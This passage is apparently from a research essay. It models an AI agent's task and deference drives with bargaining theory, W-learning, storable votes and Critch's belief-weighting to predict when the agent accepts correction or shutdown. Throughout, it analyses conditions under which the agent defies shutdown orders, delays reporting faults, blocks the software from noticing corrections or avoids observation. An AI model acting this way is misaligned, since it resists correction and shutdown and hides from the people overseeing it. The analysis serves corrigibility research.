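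Suppose D controls whether the agent pauses in routine episodes and T controls what the agent does in the conflict. D's best threat is to pause every time, which takes 99 away from T and adds 0.099 to D's total. T's best threat is to defy the human. If both drives carried out their threats, T would get 1 and D would get 0.099. With these payoffs as the fallback, the agent always complies once D's bargaining power reaches about 0.009, and with equal power it never pauses. If T also controlled the routine episodes, it could get its maximum of 100 without an agreement, and the agent would never comply, however high p was (own arithmetic).

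D's control over the routine work therefore matters more here than its bargaining power. Both threats in the example are credible because each drive would gain by carrying out its own. Many threats are less credible. If T threatened to abandon its own 99 repairs, for example, it would lose far more than D would, so D could ignore the threat.

Nash avoided this difficulty by assuming that threats are binding. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that people can often bind themselves to their threats, and in most later bargaining theory a threat counts only if the party making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Ngo's concern about enforcing deals between drives applies to threats too. Training might also discourage harmful threats, since an agent that sometimes ruined its own work to punish one of its drives would probably score badly.

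### Candidates for parties in one mind

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds of fallback for moral theories that "bargain" within one person:

- *The worst point for each party*, which they call the anti-utopia point. Each party receives the lowest utility that any option gives it. The analyst can look for this minimum among all options or only among the Pareto-optimal ones.
- *The random dictator.* A lottery selects one party, with a probability equal to its bargaining power, and the agent does whatever that party likes best.
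- *An outside default*, which doesn't depend on the parties' utilities for the available options. Examples are doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The table applies the formula to the first two and to three possible defaults (own arithmetic).

| If the drives do not agree | T's fallback | D's fallback | Probability of compliance | With p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each drive gets its worst total | 0 | 0 | 100p, reaching 1 at p = 0.01 | 1 |
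| A random dictator decides | 100(1 − p) | 1.099p | Reaches 1 at p of about 0.095 | 0.30 |
| Routine work continues, but the conflict deadlocks | 99 | 0 | p | 0.05 |
| T simply acts alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops by default in a conflict | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst point may be impossible to reach. In the standing example, T gets 0 only if the agent pauses every time and complies, which is the best possible result for D, so no policy gives both drives 0. That would take an event outside the model, such as a crash that ends the whole run and satisfies neither drive.

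This fallback can also depend on options that neither drive would choose. If the worst point is calculated over all options, including the sabotage option from the discussion of normalisation (worth −1,100 to T and 0 to D), T's fallback falls to −1,100, and D needs a bargaining power of only 0.0008 to secure full compliance (own arithmetic). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to calculate the worst point over Pareto-optimal options only, which leaves T's fallback at 0 and the bargaining power D needs at 0.01.

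The random dictator also has a weakness, because the fallback is undefined when a party has several favourite options. In the standing example, D's only favourite is to pause every time and comply. But if D gave no weight to routine pauses, it might equally well let the work go ahead. The random dictator would then leave T with 100 − p and D with p, and the agent would comply with probability p. At p = 0.095, a preference for routine pauses too slight ever to cause one raises the probability of compliance from 0.095 to about 1 (own arithmetic).

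Another option is to derive the fallback from the theory itself. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) extends Nash's axioms to problems that come without a disagreement outcome. The extended axioms select the settlement and reference point that together maximize the Nash product. If the reference point has to be a feasible policy, the settlement in the standing example is full compliance with no pauses. The reference point is to pause in every routine episode and defy the human in the conflict, which is also where the threats in the earlier example led (own arithmetic). This method removes an arbitrary choice, but the reference point is still not a prediction of what the agent would do if its drives failed to agree.

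Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of bargaining between moral theories is only metaphorical, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They see the task as choosing a fallback that makes the whole bargaining theory give satisfactory advice, and they do not claim to have found the right one.

### When a weak drive prevails outright

A party with very little bargaining power can still get exactly what it wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens for two parties and two options, together with all lotteries between them. Party 1 prefers option a_1 and party 2 prefers option a_2. The Nash rule selects a_2 outright if

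p_2/p_1 > [(u_1(a_1) − u_1(a_2)) / (u_1(a_2) − u_1(d))] × [(u_2(a_2) − u_2(d)) / (u_2(a_2) − u_2(a_1))].

Here d is the disagreement point, and party 1 is assumed to do better under a_2 than at its fallback. The left side compares the parties' powers. The first fraction on the right is what party 1 loses by giving in, divided by what it would then still lose from a breakdown. The second is party 2's gain over its fallback, divided by the difference between winning and losing the dispute. A weak party 2 therefore prevails if party 1 loses little by giving in compared with what it would lose from a breakdown. A good fallback also helps party 2.

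In the running example, party 1 is T, party 2 is D, and the options are defiance and compliance. If both fallbacks are 0, the right side is 1/99, so D prevails with any bargaining power p above 0.01. If T's fallback were 90, D would need p above 0.1. As T's fallback rises towards 99, the right side grows without limit and the p that D needs approaches 1 (own arithmetic).

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derived the condition while asking whether bargaining prevents fanaticism, in which a theory that a person barely believes determines what she does. One of their examples is a woman who devotes her life to insect suffering because there are so many insects, even though she is almost sure that they feel nothing. They conclude that the Nash rule resists fanaticism better than a weighted sum does but does not always prevent it, and that whether fanaticism occurs in realistic cases depends partly on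 the disagreement point.

The condition that lets a weak D prevail doesn't distinguish between good drives and bad ones. People who want an agent to accept correction may welcome a fallback that makes a weak D decisive, but a weak drive to conceal mistakes could prevail in the same way if concealment hindered T only slightly and a breakdown would hinder it a lot.

### What could serve as a fallback in a trained network

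A philosopher designing a rule for moral uncertainty can pick the fallback that gives the best advice, but a description of a trained agent has to match what the agent does. Plant concedes that inner bargaining is only a metaphor, and that one can adjust it to get different outcomes, though one would want a rationale for each adjustment. This is a serious objection when the metaphor is applied to a trained agent. If the agent complies in half of its conflicts, D's bargaining power could be 0.5 with a deadlock as the fallback, 0.066 with a random dictator, or 0.005 with the worst point (own arithmetic). A model that leaves both p and the fallback open can fit any rate of compliance, so the choice of fallback needs separate evidence.

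Inaction is the most familiar candidate. But a neural network computes an output for every input, so it does nothing only if it has learned to, or if the software around it stops the run, for instance after a time limit. It also matters how D values inaction. If dropping the job counts as accepting the correction, idling for the whole run gives T 0 and D 1. D then has no reason to accept less than full compliance, and the drives bargain over routine pauses instead. With p = 0.1, the agent complies in the conflict and pauses in about 10 of the 99 routine episodes (own arithmetic).

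The strongest drive might simply determine what the agent does. Plant gives the example of a diner with 60 per cent confidence in a moral view that permits eating factory-farmed meat and 40 per cent in one that condemns it. The stronger view could overpower the weaker, and the diner would order the meat. Plant expects this to be the exception, because each view is entitled to a share of the diner's future time and money, and the weaker one could refuse to cooperate later. A deference drive has no such leverage unless it controls something T needs. If T controls all of the agent's actions, the agent never complies.

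In the bargaining theory of the economists Esteban and Sákovics, the agreement depends on how open conflict would be resolved. In the standing example, suppose the drives would fight over the conflict episode if they did not settle, and D would have a w percent chance of winning. T's fallback is then 100 − w and D's is w, and the formula gives q = w whatever the value of p (own arithmetic). The fight wastes nothing, so the drives gain nothing by settling, and the agent behaves as it would have without bargaining. Bargaining power therefore affects compliance only if disagreement would be wasteful.

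Developers could instead supply the fallback themselves, for example with a rule in the surrounding software that halts the current job if the agent reaches no decision within a minute of a correction arriving. If the rule always works, the fallback is 99 for T and 1 for D, and the agent complies every time, however weak its deference drive is. If the rule fails one time in ten and the job then goes through, the agent complies nine times in ten (own arithmetic). People can inspect and test such a rule, unlike the other candidates. But the software has to recognise that a correction has arrived, and T would gain from any way of working that prevented the software from doing so.

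Researchers could also use a built-in stop to test whether the disagreement point actually affects the agent's behavior. They could run the same trained agent under two time-out rules, one that halts the job and one that lets it continue, and tell the agent which rule is in force. The rule should apply only if the agent fails to decide, not if it decides to defy, and the agent should have enough time that the rule never takes effect. If the agent adds up utilities with fixed weights, the rule should make no difference, because neither rule changes the results of complying or defying. If its drives bargain as Nash described, it should comply more often under the rule that halts the job.

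Such a difference could also arise because the agent takes the halting rule as a hint that its developers want it to stop, and complies. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some agents that the rule was set at random. If there were no difference, fixed weights would be the simpler model, although the drives might be bargaining from some other fallback that the time-out rule doesn't affect.

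## Whether a drive with little at stake in most episodes can hold its ground

The high rates of compliance calculated so far depend on how many episodes the drives settle at once. Most of the calculations for the standing example assumed one agreement covering all 100 episodes, in which D gave up routine pauses and T gave up the conflict. If the drives settled each episode as it came, D would have nothing to offer T when the conflict arrived.

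### One agreement or a hundred

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much this matters with the case of Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal confidence in two moral theories. Under total utilitarianism, which ranks options by total well-being, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and funding the extinction work is much better than helping the homeless. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but killing one is much worse than letting two die. The table gives the value of each combination, first under utilitarianism and then under common-sense morality.

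| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

Each choice is worth 19 points to one theory and 1 point to the other (own arithmetic). If the theories bargain over the two choices separately, and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, then under the Nash rule Jenny should toss a fair coin for each choice. A single choice between two options leaves the theories nothing to trade, so it doesn't matter that one has far more at stake. Each theory gets 0 points on average from the two coin tosses (own arithmetic).

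If the theories bargain over both choices together, Jenny lets two die and funds the work on extinction, which gives each theory 9. Each theory gets its preferred option on the choice where it has the most at stake. Her confidence is split evenly here, but the same combination wins as long as each theory has at least 5 per cent of it (own arithmetic).

The same is true of the standing example. Suppose D's bargaining power is 0.1 and each drive's fallback is its worst outcome. If the drives settle each episode separately, the agent pauses in a tenth of the routine episodes and complies with probability 0.1. T's expected payoff is 90 and D's is 0.11. If they settle the whole run at once, the agent never pauses and always complies, so T gets 99 and D gets 1 (own arithmetic). Both drives do better because D gives up its claim to pauses in the 99 routine episodes, which would add almost nothing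 to its own payoff but take much more from T's.

Whole-run bargaining therefore takes account of the stakes without comparing the drives' scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the relevant comparison as one within each theory, between the stakes of this choice and those of a typical choice. For D, the stakes in the conflict are 91 times those of its average episode, while for T the conflict is an episode like any other (own arithmetic). Kaczmarek and colleagues find it intuitive that a person facing a series of choices should give priority, in each, to the theory on which it has higher stakes than the others.

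D is effective here because conflicts are rare. With a bargaining power of 0.1 and fallbacks of 0, it can win up to ten conflicts in a run of 100 episodes. If half the episodes were conflicts, the agent would comply in only a fifth of those conflicts (own arithmetic).

### The objection from small worlds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on scope against the Nash rule. In principle, a person should treat her whole life as one decision, but nobody can. A usable theory therefore has to give roughly the right answer when she considers a smaller problem on its own. There are many ways to carve out a smaller problem, and none is privileged, so the answer should stay broadly the same across them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this small-world consistency. The Nash rule violates it, since Jenny tosses two coins or none depending on how she describes her situation.

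They argue that a weighted sum avoids the problem, provided all the theories agree that the issues are separable. This is true if the weights and scales are fixed in advance, but less clear for the normalised version they tentatively prefer, whose scales depend on the available options. If Jenny normalised by range for each choice separately, both theories would have a range of 1 each time, and with equal confidence in them she would be indifferent in both choices. If she normalised across all four combinations, she would let two die and fund the work on extinction (own arithmetic). To avoid the problem, she would have to normalise over a broader set of options that stayed the same across choices.

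The objection applies differently to a model of a trained agent, because a network may settle some matters separately and others together. Inconsistency would then be a feature of the agent's behaviour, not a reason to reject the model. But the analyst has to find out which episodes each bargain covers. Suppose the drives settle ten episodes at a time and D's bargaining power is 0.1. In the batch that contains the conflict, D gives up nine pauses and the agent always complies. In the other nine batches, D has nothing better to trade for, so the agent pauses in a tenth of the episodes, or nine pauses in all (own arithmetic). An observer who assumed one agreement for the whole run would have trouble explaining those pauses.

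### Little to trade and nothing to trade

The small value D gets from routine pauses can also affect the fallback. Suppose each drive's fallback is the lowest total it receives under any Pareto-optimal policy. When a routine pause is worth 0.001 to D, both fallbacks are 0, and with p = 0.1 the agent always complies.

Suppose a pause is worth exactly 0 to D. Pausing then lowers T's payoff without raising D's, so no Pareto-optimal policy includes it. T's lowest payoff under a Pareto-optimal policy is 99, when the agent never pauses and complies in the conflict. The fallbacks change from 0 for both drives to 99 for T and 0 for D. The probability of compliance falls from 1 to p, which is 0.1 (own arithmetic).

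D's outcome gets much worse only when D has nothing to trade, with no gradual decline before that. If a pause were worth only a billionth of a unit to D, T's fallback would still be 0 and the agent would still always comply.

A real agent's behaviour is unlikely to depend on a difference too small to measure. Leaving out policies that are not Pareto optimal causes the jump. Counting every policy would keep T's fallback at 0 whether or not D cared about pauses, but options such as sabotage would affect the bargain again. A fallback outside the drives' control, such as a crash that left both with 0, would also remove the jump.

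The jump makes more sense if T's fallback represents D's threat to pause in every routine episode. If D gains nothing from pausing, the threat is no longer credible, and D loses its only leverage outside the conflict.

The zero case may also be the realistic one, because a deference drive of the kind shard theorists describe may be inactive during a routine repair. Developers might try to give D a small stake in ordinary check-ins so that it has something to concede. That would help only if the drives bargain over many episodes at once and the fallback depends on D's routine stakes, and developers currently cannot confirm either condition.

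### Reopening the bargain when the conflict arrives

A whole-run agreement also has a timing problem. T benefits in every routine episode, because the agent doesn't pause, but has to give something up only when a correction arrives. By then D has already made many of its concessions, and T would do better to renegotiate.

Suppose the drives do bargain again at the conflict, with R routine episodes still to come and a fallback of 0 for each drive over the rest of the run. The pauses D has already given up no longer count. T can gain at most R + 1 from the remaining episodes, including the conflict itself, and complying costs it 1. The compliance formula then gives

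q = min(1, p(R + 1)).

With p = 0.1, the agent always complies if at least nine routine episodes remain, complies half the time if four remain, and complies one time in ten if the conflict comes last (own arithmetic). D has leverage because a breakdown would put the remaining work at risk. The result depends little on the assumption that T loses everything in a breakdown. If the agent would instead defy the human and then pause in every remaining episode, ten episodes would have to remain, rather than nine, for it to always comply (own arithmetic).

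If the conflict is equally likely to fall anywhere in the run, reopening the bargain does limited damage to a D with moderate power. The average probability of compliance is 0.955 when p = 0.1 but only 0.505 when p = 0.01, even though a binding agreement would have secured full compliance in that case (own arithmetic). These averages assume that T can't influence when corrections arrive. A task drive that planned ahead would do better if corrections came late, so the agent might delay reporting a fault until its work was nearly finished.

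D is less likely to prevail when the order is to shut down, because compliance also ends the remaining episodes. T loses R + 1 by complying, which is everything it could still gain, and D has no later episodes in which to offer cooperation. The probability of compliance is p, whatever the value of R in this run (own arithmetic). With p = 0.1, an agent that would reliably drop a single half-finished job would accept a shutdown only one time in ten.

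A single rule covers both kinds of order. If complying costs T a fraction f of what it could still gain, then

q = min(1, p/f).

The value of f is 1/(R + 1) for correcting a single job and 1 for a shutdown. With p = 0.1, an order to abandon half the remaining work would succeed one time in five (own arithmetic). People who tested such an agent only with small corrections would therefore overestimate its willingness to be shut down.

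A binding agreement between the drives would help with late shutdown orders. If it were made at the start of the run and the timing of the order were known, the agent would comply with probability min(1, 100p/(R + 1)), where R is the number of routine episodes remaining. With p = 0.1, the agent would always comply if at most nine routine episodes remained, one time in five if 49 remained, and one time in ten if the order came in the first episode. If the timing were unknown and the order equally likely to come in any episode, the agreement would have the agent comply only when 31 or fewer routine episodes remained, because D gains the same from a shutdown whenever it happens, while T loses less from a late one. The agent would therefore defy any order in the first 68 episodes, when stopping it would prevent the most unwanted work (own arithmetic).

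The commitment problem affects corrections and shutdowns differently. When a correction leaves most of the work intact, a D with p = 0.1 usually keeps its position even if T can reopen the deal, but if the correction ends the work, D may have only a small chance even if the agreement is perfectly enforced. These calculations also assume that the drives agree on how likely a conflict is. If they disagree, D may also lose weight over uneventful episodes.

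### Control by the drive that would lose most

An agent can let rare, strong interests count without any agreement between its drives. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed a method for robots that pursue several goals at once. The parts of the robot that pursue these goals, which Humphrys called agents, correspond to drives here. In each situation, every drive suggests an action and gives it a number W, and the robot takes the action with the highest W. Each drive learns its W from what happens when the robot takes another drive's action instead.

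Each drive first learns by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. For drive i, Q_i(x, a) estimates the total reward it will receive if the robot takes action a in situation x and acts in that drive's interest afterwards. Rewards count for less the later they arrive. When another drive wins, drive i updates its W as follows:

W_i(x) := (1 − α)W_i(x) + α[Q_i(x, a_i) − (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y, b))].

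Here a_i is the action that drive i proposed. The robot took the winning drive's action instead, which gave drive i a reward of r_i and led to situation y. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of future rewards. The expression in square brackets is the reward drive i predicted if the robot took a_i, minus the sum of the reward it received and the discounted reward it can still expect. The learning rate α falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which makes W the average of the drive's losses in that situation while the same rival remains in control.

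The winning drive doesn't update its W. If it did, its W would fall towards 0, because its expected loss is zero when its own action is taken. Another drive would then overtake it, and control would keep switching between drives. Instead, another drive can win only by raising its own W above the winner's. Humphrys sketches a proof that the competition in each situation eventually ends, with a winner whose W is at least as high as the loss it causes any other drive.

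Which drive wins can depend on which was in control first. In one of Humphrys's examples, the first drive loses 3 when the second is in control, and the second loses 9 when the third is in control. No other pairing causes a loss. If the second drive starts in control, the first overtakes it with a W of 3 and keeps control, because the others lose nothing under it. If the third drive starts in control, the second overtakes it with a W of 9, and the first drive's W of 3 is too low to overtake the second. Two agents with identical drives might therefore treat the same correction differently because different drives were in control first.

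In the running example, T would lose 1 from a routine pause and D would lose 0.001 without one, so T controls the routine episodes. In the conflict, each would lose 1, and D wins if its rewards are even slightly larger than T's (own arithmetic). D then gets the episode where it has much at stake without having conceded anything earlier, and there is no deal for T to reopen.

W-learning compares losses on a common scale, a drawback that Nash bargaining avoids. If all of one drive's rewards are ten times as large as another's, it wins more situations, even if both have the same goals. Humphrys intended this, so that a designer could build a strong or a weak version of the same drive. With two drives and two options, W-learning makes the same choice as a weighted sum with fixed weights, so a task with enough at stake can still override D.

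The two methods diverge when there are more drives. Suppose D would lose 1 if the agent defied a correction, and three task drives would each lose 0.4 if it complied. Adding up the losses favours defiance, by 1.2 to 1, but under W-learning the agent complies because D has the most to lose (own arithmetic). In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) expected additive methods to neglect a drive facing a loss it could never recover from, because the majority could outvote it, but had not yet tested them. D would be in this position if a human wanted to stop an irreversible action.

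Whether the deference drive (D) could win a shutdown depends on how much the task drive (T) values later episodes. If T gains 1 per episode and values each later episode at 0.6 of the one before, it has at most 2.5 at stake, even in an endless run. If the factor is 0.99, its stake can approach 100 (own arithmetic). Restraining a task drive that values later episodes more would therefore take a much stronger deference drive.

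### What Humphrys's robots did

The 1995 study tested the idea on a simulated robot in a small grid world. The robot had to carry food to a nest while avoiding a moving predator. Separate drives sought food, sought the nest and avoided the predator. An evolutionary search chose the size of each drive's rewards by keeping the combinations that scored best and varying them.

When the penalty for meeting the predator was small, the predator-avoiding drive controlled 16 per cent of possible situations in the best robot, which gathered 3.65 pieces of food and met the predator 0.41 times per run. When the penalty for one meeting equalled the reward for 100 pieces of food, the drive controlled 63 per cent of situations, and the robot gathered 2.6 pieces of food per run and didn't meet the predator in its 200 test runs. At an intermediate penalty, the drive mostly took over when the robot sensed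 the predator nearby. When no predator was in sight, the other two drives competed as though the predator-avoiding drive did not exist.

A drive can thus be irrelevant in many situations and decisive in others. But the drive gained this position because the search scored robots on how often they met a predator, not merely because predators were dangerous. As the search penalized meetings more heavily, the gap between the drive's high and low rewards grew from 0.17 to 1.80 (own arithmetic). A training process that seldom checked how an agent handled corrections would put no similar pressure on D.

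In the 1996 study, a simulated house robot had eight drives, including ones for cleaning up dirt, putting out fires and watching strangers. A handwritten program that ranked fires strictly above people and people strictly above dirt scored 8.6 points per 100 steps. W-learning scored 13.4. Negotiated W-learning, a version in which each drive calculated its loss directly from the action a rival proposed, scored 18.2. The best results came from pursuing several goals along the way, which a strict ranking made difficult.

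The scores don't show that comparing losses is the best approach. A simpler rule that gave control to the drive expecting the largest reward scored 15.3, better than ordinary W-learning. Humphrys thought the house offered few chances for one drive to gain a lot by diverting another slightly, and left open which approach was better. The hand-written program is also a weak test of strict priority for deference, since the scoring system rewarded cleaning and guarding as well as putting out fires.

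In ordinary W-learning, a drive can't raise its W for a conflict it can't recognise, which matters especially for D. The fire-fighting drive could sense the direction of smoke but not of dirt, so it used the same W whether or not the dirt-seeking drive would oppose it. Giving the drives a view of the full situation when they learned W raised the score from 13.4 to 14.9. If D couldn't tell the conflict over correction from a routine episode, its W would be its average loss, about 0.011, and T, with a W of 1, would win all 100 episodes, including the conflict (own arithmetic).

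### Rationing claims of urgency

Humphrys's drives learn their losses by a fixed rule and have no way to misstate them. A drive sophisticated enough to bargain might exaggerate its losses. T could present every job as critical, and D could present every missed pause as an emergency. One remedy, from the economics of committees, is to limit how often a party can claim urgency.

*Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) describes a committee that takes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member receives one vote per meeting and may use it or save it for later, but can't borrow future votes. The option with more votes wins. If the votes are tied, the committee counts the preferences of members who cast none, and a coin toss settles any remaining tie. The number of votes a member casts shows how strongly they feel, so members don't have to report it.

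Casella works through the case of two members and two meetings. Each member is for or against a proposal with a strength between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's preference. At the second meeting, both use all their remaining votes because there is no later meeting to save them for. At the first, a member should vote if the issue matters more to them than an average issue, discounted for the delay, and otherwise save the vote. If all strengths are equally likely and there is no discounting, the threshold is 0.5. Being able to save votes then raises each member's expected gain over random decisions from 0.25 to 0.281, or 12.5 per cent (own arithmetic). Members win more often on issues they care about a lot and less often on those they hardly care about.

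Suppose T and D each received a vote in every episode. D would save its votes in routine episodes, while T would use one each time to prevent a pause. If the conflict came in the twentieth episode, D would have 20 votes and T would have one. T could save its votes too, but coin tosses would then settle the first 19 episodes, and T would lose 9.5 of them on average. In return, its chance of winning the conflict would rise from zero to one half, an average gain of only 0.5 (own arithmetic). If the conflict were over a shutdown order, T would have much more to lose and so a better reason to save.

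Storable votes also reduce the commitment problem. Casella contrasts them with vote trading, in which members exchange promises that some institution has to enforce. A member who saves votes doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. When one member casts several votes on an issue, the others automatically gain influence over the remaining issues. D's saved votes would likewise give it a direct claim on the conflict, so T couldn't accept 19 concessions and then refuse to concede in return.

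Casella proves that this remedy brings gains with two members but finds counterexamples with more, although she expects gains if there are enough members, if their preferences aren't too polarised or if the series of decisions is long. The members in her model also draw their preferences independently from the same distribution, whereas D has one overriding interest and T has a hundred equal ones. Once the conflict has passed, D has no reason to save votes, so it would use each new one on a routine pause, and T would have to accept a coin toss or use votes of its own.

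In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that participants didn't follow the theoretically correct strategies, which are difficult to calculate. But participants did cast more votes when they cared more, and the groups did nearly as well as the theory predicted. A fairly crude deference drive might therefore work in a storable-votes system, if it could tell important episodes from unimportant ones.

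Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, limit how often each party can make a strong claim. The parties face many independent copies of the same decision, and each knows its own preferences but not the other's. They state their preferences for all the copies, and each party's statements must match the expected frequencies. A party that feels strongly about one issue in a hundred may therefore make a strong claim about one in a hundred. Each party does best by being as truthful as the quota allows, and the loss caused by private information becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one of the paper's definitions of approximate truthfulness. The main theorem still holds with a looser bound, and the share of false statements still shrinks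 towards zero.

In the standing example, D could report one interest as urgent and would have to report the other 99 as minor. Using the urgent report on a routine pause would gain D 0.001 and lose it 1 in the conflict, so D would not benefit from exaggerating. T, for which all episodes are alike, could not report any of them as more urgent than the rest. As Jackson and Sonnenschein point out, the mechanism doesn't require comparing the parties' scales. Unlike W-learning, it therefore doesn't favour a drive merely because its rewards are large.

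Quotas work less well for rare events in short runs. Suppose each of 100 episodes has an independent 1 per cent chance of being a conflict, and D has one urgent claim. The chance of two or more conflicts is 26 per cent, and on average 37 per cent of conflicts would exceed the quota. With 10,000 episodes and 100 claims, only about 4 per cent would exceed it (own arithmetic). Corrections may also come in clusters, for example when people discover a fault that affects many jobs. D could then run out of claims when people are correcting the agent most often.

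Both schemes also need a reliable count of the votes or claims each drive has used. A secretary can keep the count for a committee, and a robot's designer can write it into the software. In a trained network, the drives would have to keep the count themselves, and T would gain from any error that left D with fewer votes or claims than it was owed.

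## Why weight shifts toward the drive that predicts better

The calculations so far assume that both drives expect the same number of human corrections. If their expectations differ, an agent that keeps fixed weights throughout a run will generally not be Pareto optimal. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must shift weight after each observation towards the party whose beliefs better predicted it. Critch, who developed the result further with Stuart Russell and Nishant Desai, was thinking of people or countries that build a machine together. Applied to drives, the result implies that D can lose most of its weight during a long stretch of work without corrections, if it expected more of them than the other drive did.

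### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) illustrates the problem with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

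If the robot splits the cake evenly, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer this bet to the even split.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r, and suppose the robot looks at the cake and then chooses the division with the highest weighted sum. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the division depends only on r. Bob gets the whole cake if r is below 1/3, Alice gets it if r is above 2/3, and they share it if r is in between.

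The robot might still use the colour to break a tie, so the proof has to rule that out too. At r = 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. Alice then gets half at most, so she can't expect more than 20. The same holds for Bob at r = 2/3. The robot could carry out the bet only if the two whole-cake options tied for the highest score, but they tie only at r = 1/2, where each scores 15 and splitting scores 20. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of the two with less than the 27 they expect from the bet. This argument depends on the option of splitting, because without it a robot with equal weights would be indifferent between the remaining options and could let the colour decide.

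Letting the weights depend on the cake's colour solves the problem. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and, on seeing a red cake, multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to red. The weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Alice (own arithmetic).

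A milder disagreement would also move the weights but might not change what the robot does. If Alice were 60 per cent sure the cake would be red and Bob 60 per cent sure it would be green, a red cake would raise her share of the weight only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would then score 18, so the robot would still split it (this report's arithmetic).

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the bet. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 from splitting (own arithmetic). For this kind of reason, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that the Pareto criterion is less compelling when people's beliefs differ. Critch's theorem concerns only what the parties would agree to beforehand, when each judges the policy by their own beliefs.

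### The proof

The proof starts from the picture used earlier for drives with shared beliefs, in which each policy is a point on a graph. T's expected utility, calculated from T's beliefs, now runs along one axis, and D's, calculated from D's beliefs, runs along the other. The region of possible points is still convex, so a Pareto-optimal policy again maximises

w_T·E_T[U_T] + w_D·E_D[U_D]

for some pair of weights, neither of them negative. The subscript on each E shows whose probabilities go into the average. Conversely, any policy that maximises this sum with both weights above zero is Pareto optimal.

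These fixed weights are consistent with the cake example because they apply to whole policies, compared before the run begins, whereas the robot applied its weights after it had seen the cake. The rest of the proof derives the weights an agent should apply partway through a run for its policy to be the best one judged from the start.

To do this, Critch turns the weighted sum into a decision problem with one decision-maker. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and an imaginary biased coin is tossed before the run, with the result hidden. With probability w_T, the world works as T believes and the decision-maker receives T's utility. With probability w_D, the world works as D believes and the decision-maker receives D's utility. A policy's average utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so a policy that is best for one is best for the other.

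In an ordinary decision problem, the best policy for the whole run is also the best policy from any later point the run might reach. By then the decision-maker has evidence about the coin. If it has seen something that T thought likely and D thought unlikely, the coin probably landed T's way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change: multiply the probability of each result by the probability that the matching drive gave to what the agent observed. After observations o_1 to o_i, the agent should therefore choose the action a that maximises

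w_T·P_T(o_1, …, o_i)·E_T[U_T | h, a] + w_D·P_D(o_1, …, o_i)·E_D[U_D | h, a].

Here h is the history so far, and P_T and P_D are the probabilities the two drives assigned to the observations, given the agent's actions. The last factor in each term is the drive's expected utility if the agent takes action a now and follows the same rule afterwards. Because that expected utility depends on later choices, the calculation has to work backwards from the final step, which is why Critch calls the result a recursion.

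The coin is a device for the proof, and Critch describes it as a fiction. It combines the question of how the world works with the question of whose utility counts, although each party may keep facts and values entirely separate. He suggests that if people act roughly this way, a shift of weight between their values might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### Predictions count, stakes do not

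Critch concludes from the recursion that the agent must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, even if another party has predicted better. The agent must also shift the parties' relative weight in proportion to how well each predicted the observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, the P factors are equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights.

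The P factors contain no utilities, so an observation moves weight regardless of how much the parties have at stake in it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer may not affect anything else the two people do, but it matters to whoever has to pay.

The same could happen with two drives. Suppose D gives a 60 per cent chance that the day's first message from an engineer will arrive before noon, and T gives it 30 per cent. Neither drive gains or loses anything from the timing, but each early message doubles D's weight relative to T's, and each late one cuts it by 43 per cent (own arithmetic). A run of early messages could lead the agent to accept a correction it would otherwise have defied.

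In whole-run bargaining, D benefited from having little at stake in routine episodes. Under Critch's rule it gets no such advantage, because its weight changes in a routine episode by as much as it would if the episode were vital to D.

The rule takes the agent's actions as given, so they are not evidence for either drive. This matters if the agent can avoid attention. Suppose it works on a disconnected machine, where nobody can intervene. If both drives account for this, each assigns probability 1 to an episode without intervention, and the weights don't change. If D alone kept predicting interventions at the usual rate, it would lose weight in every such episode. A deference drive must therefore predict accurately when people can intervene, as well as how often they do.

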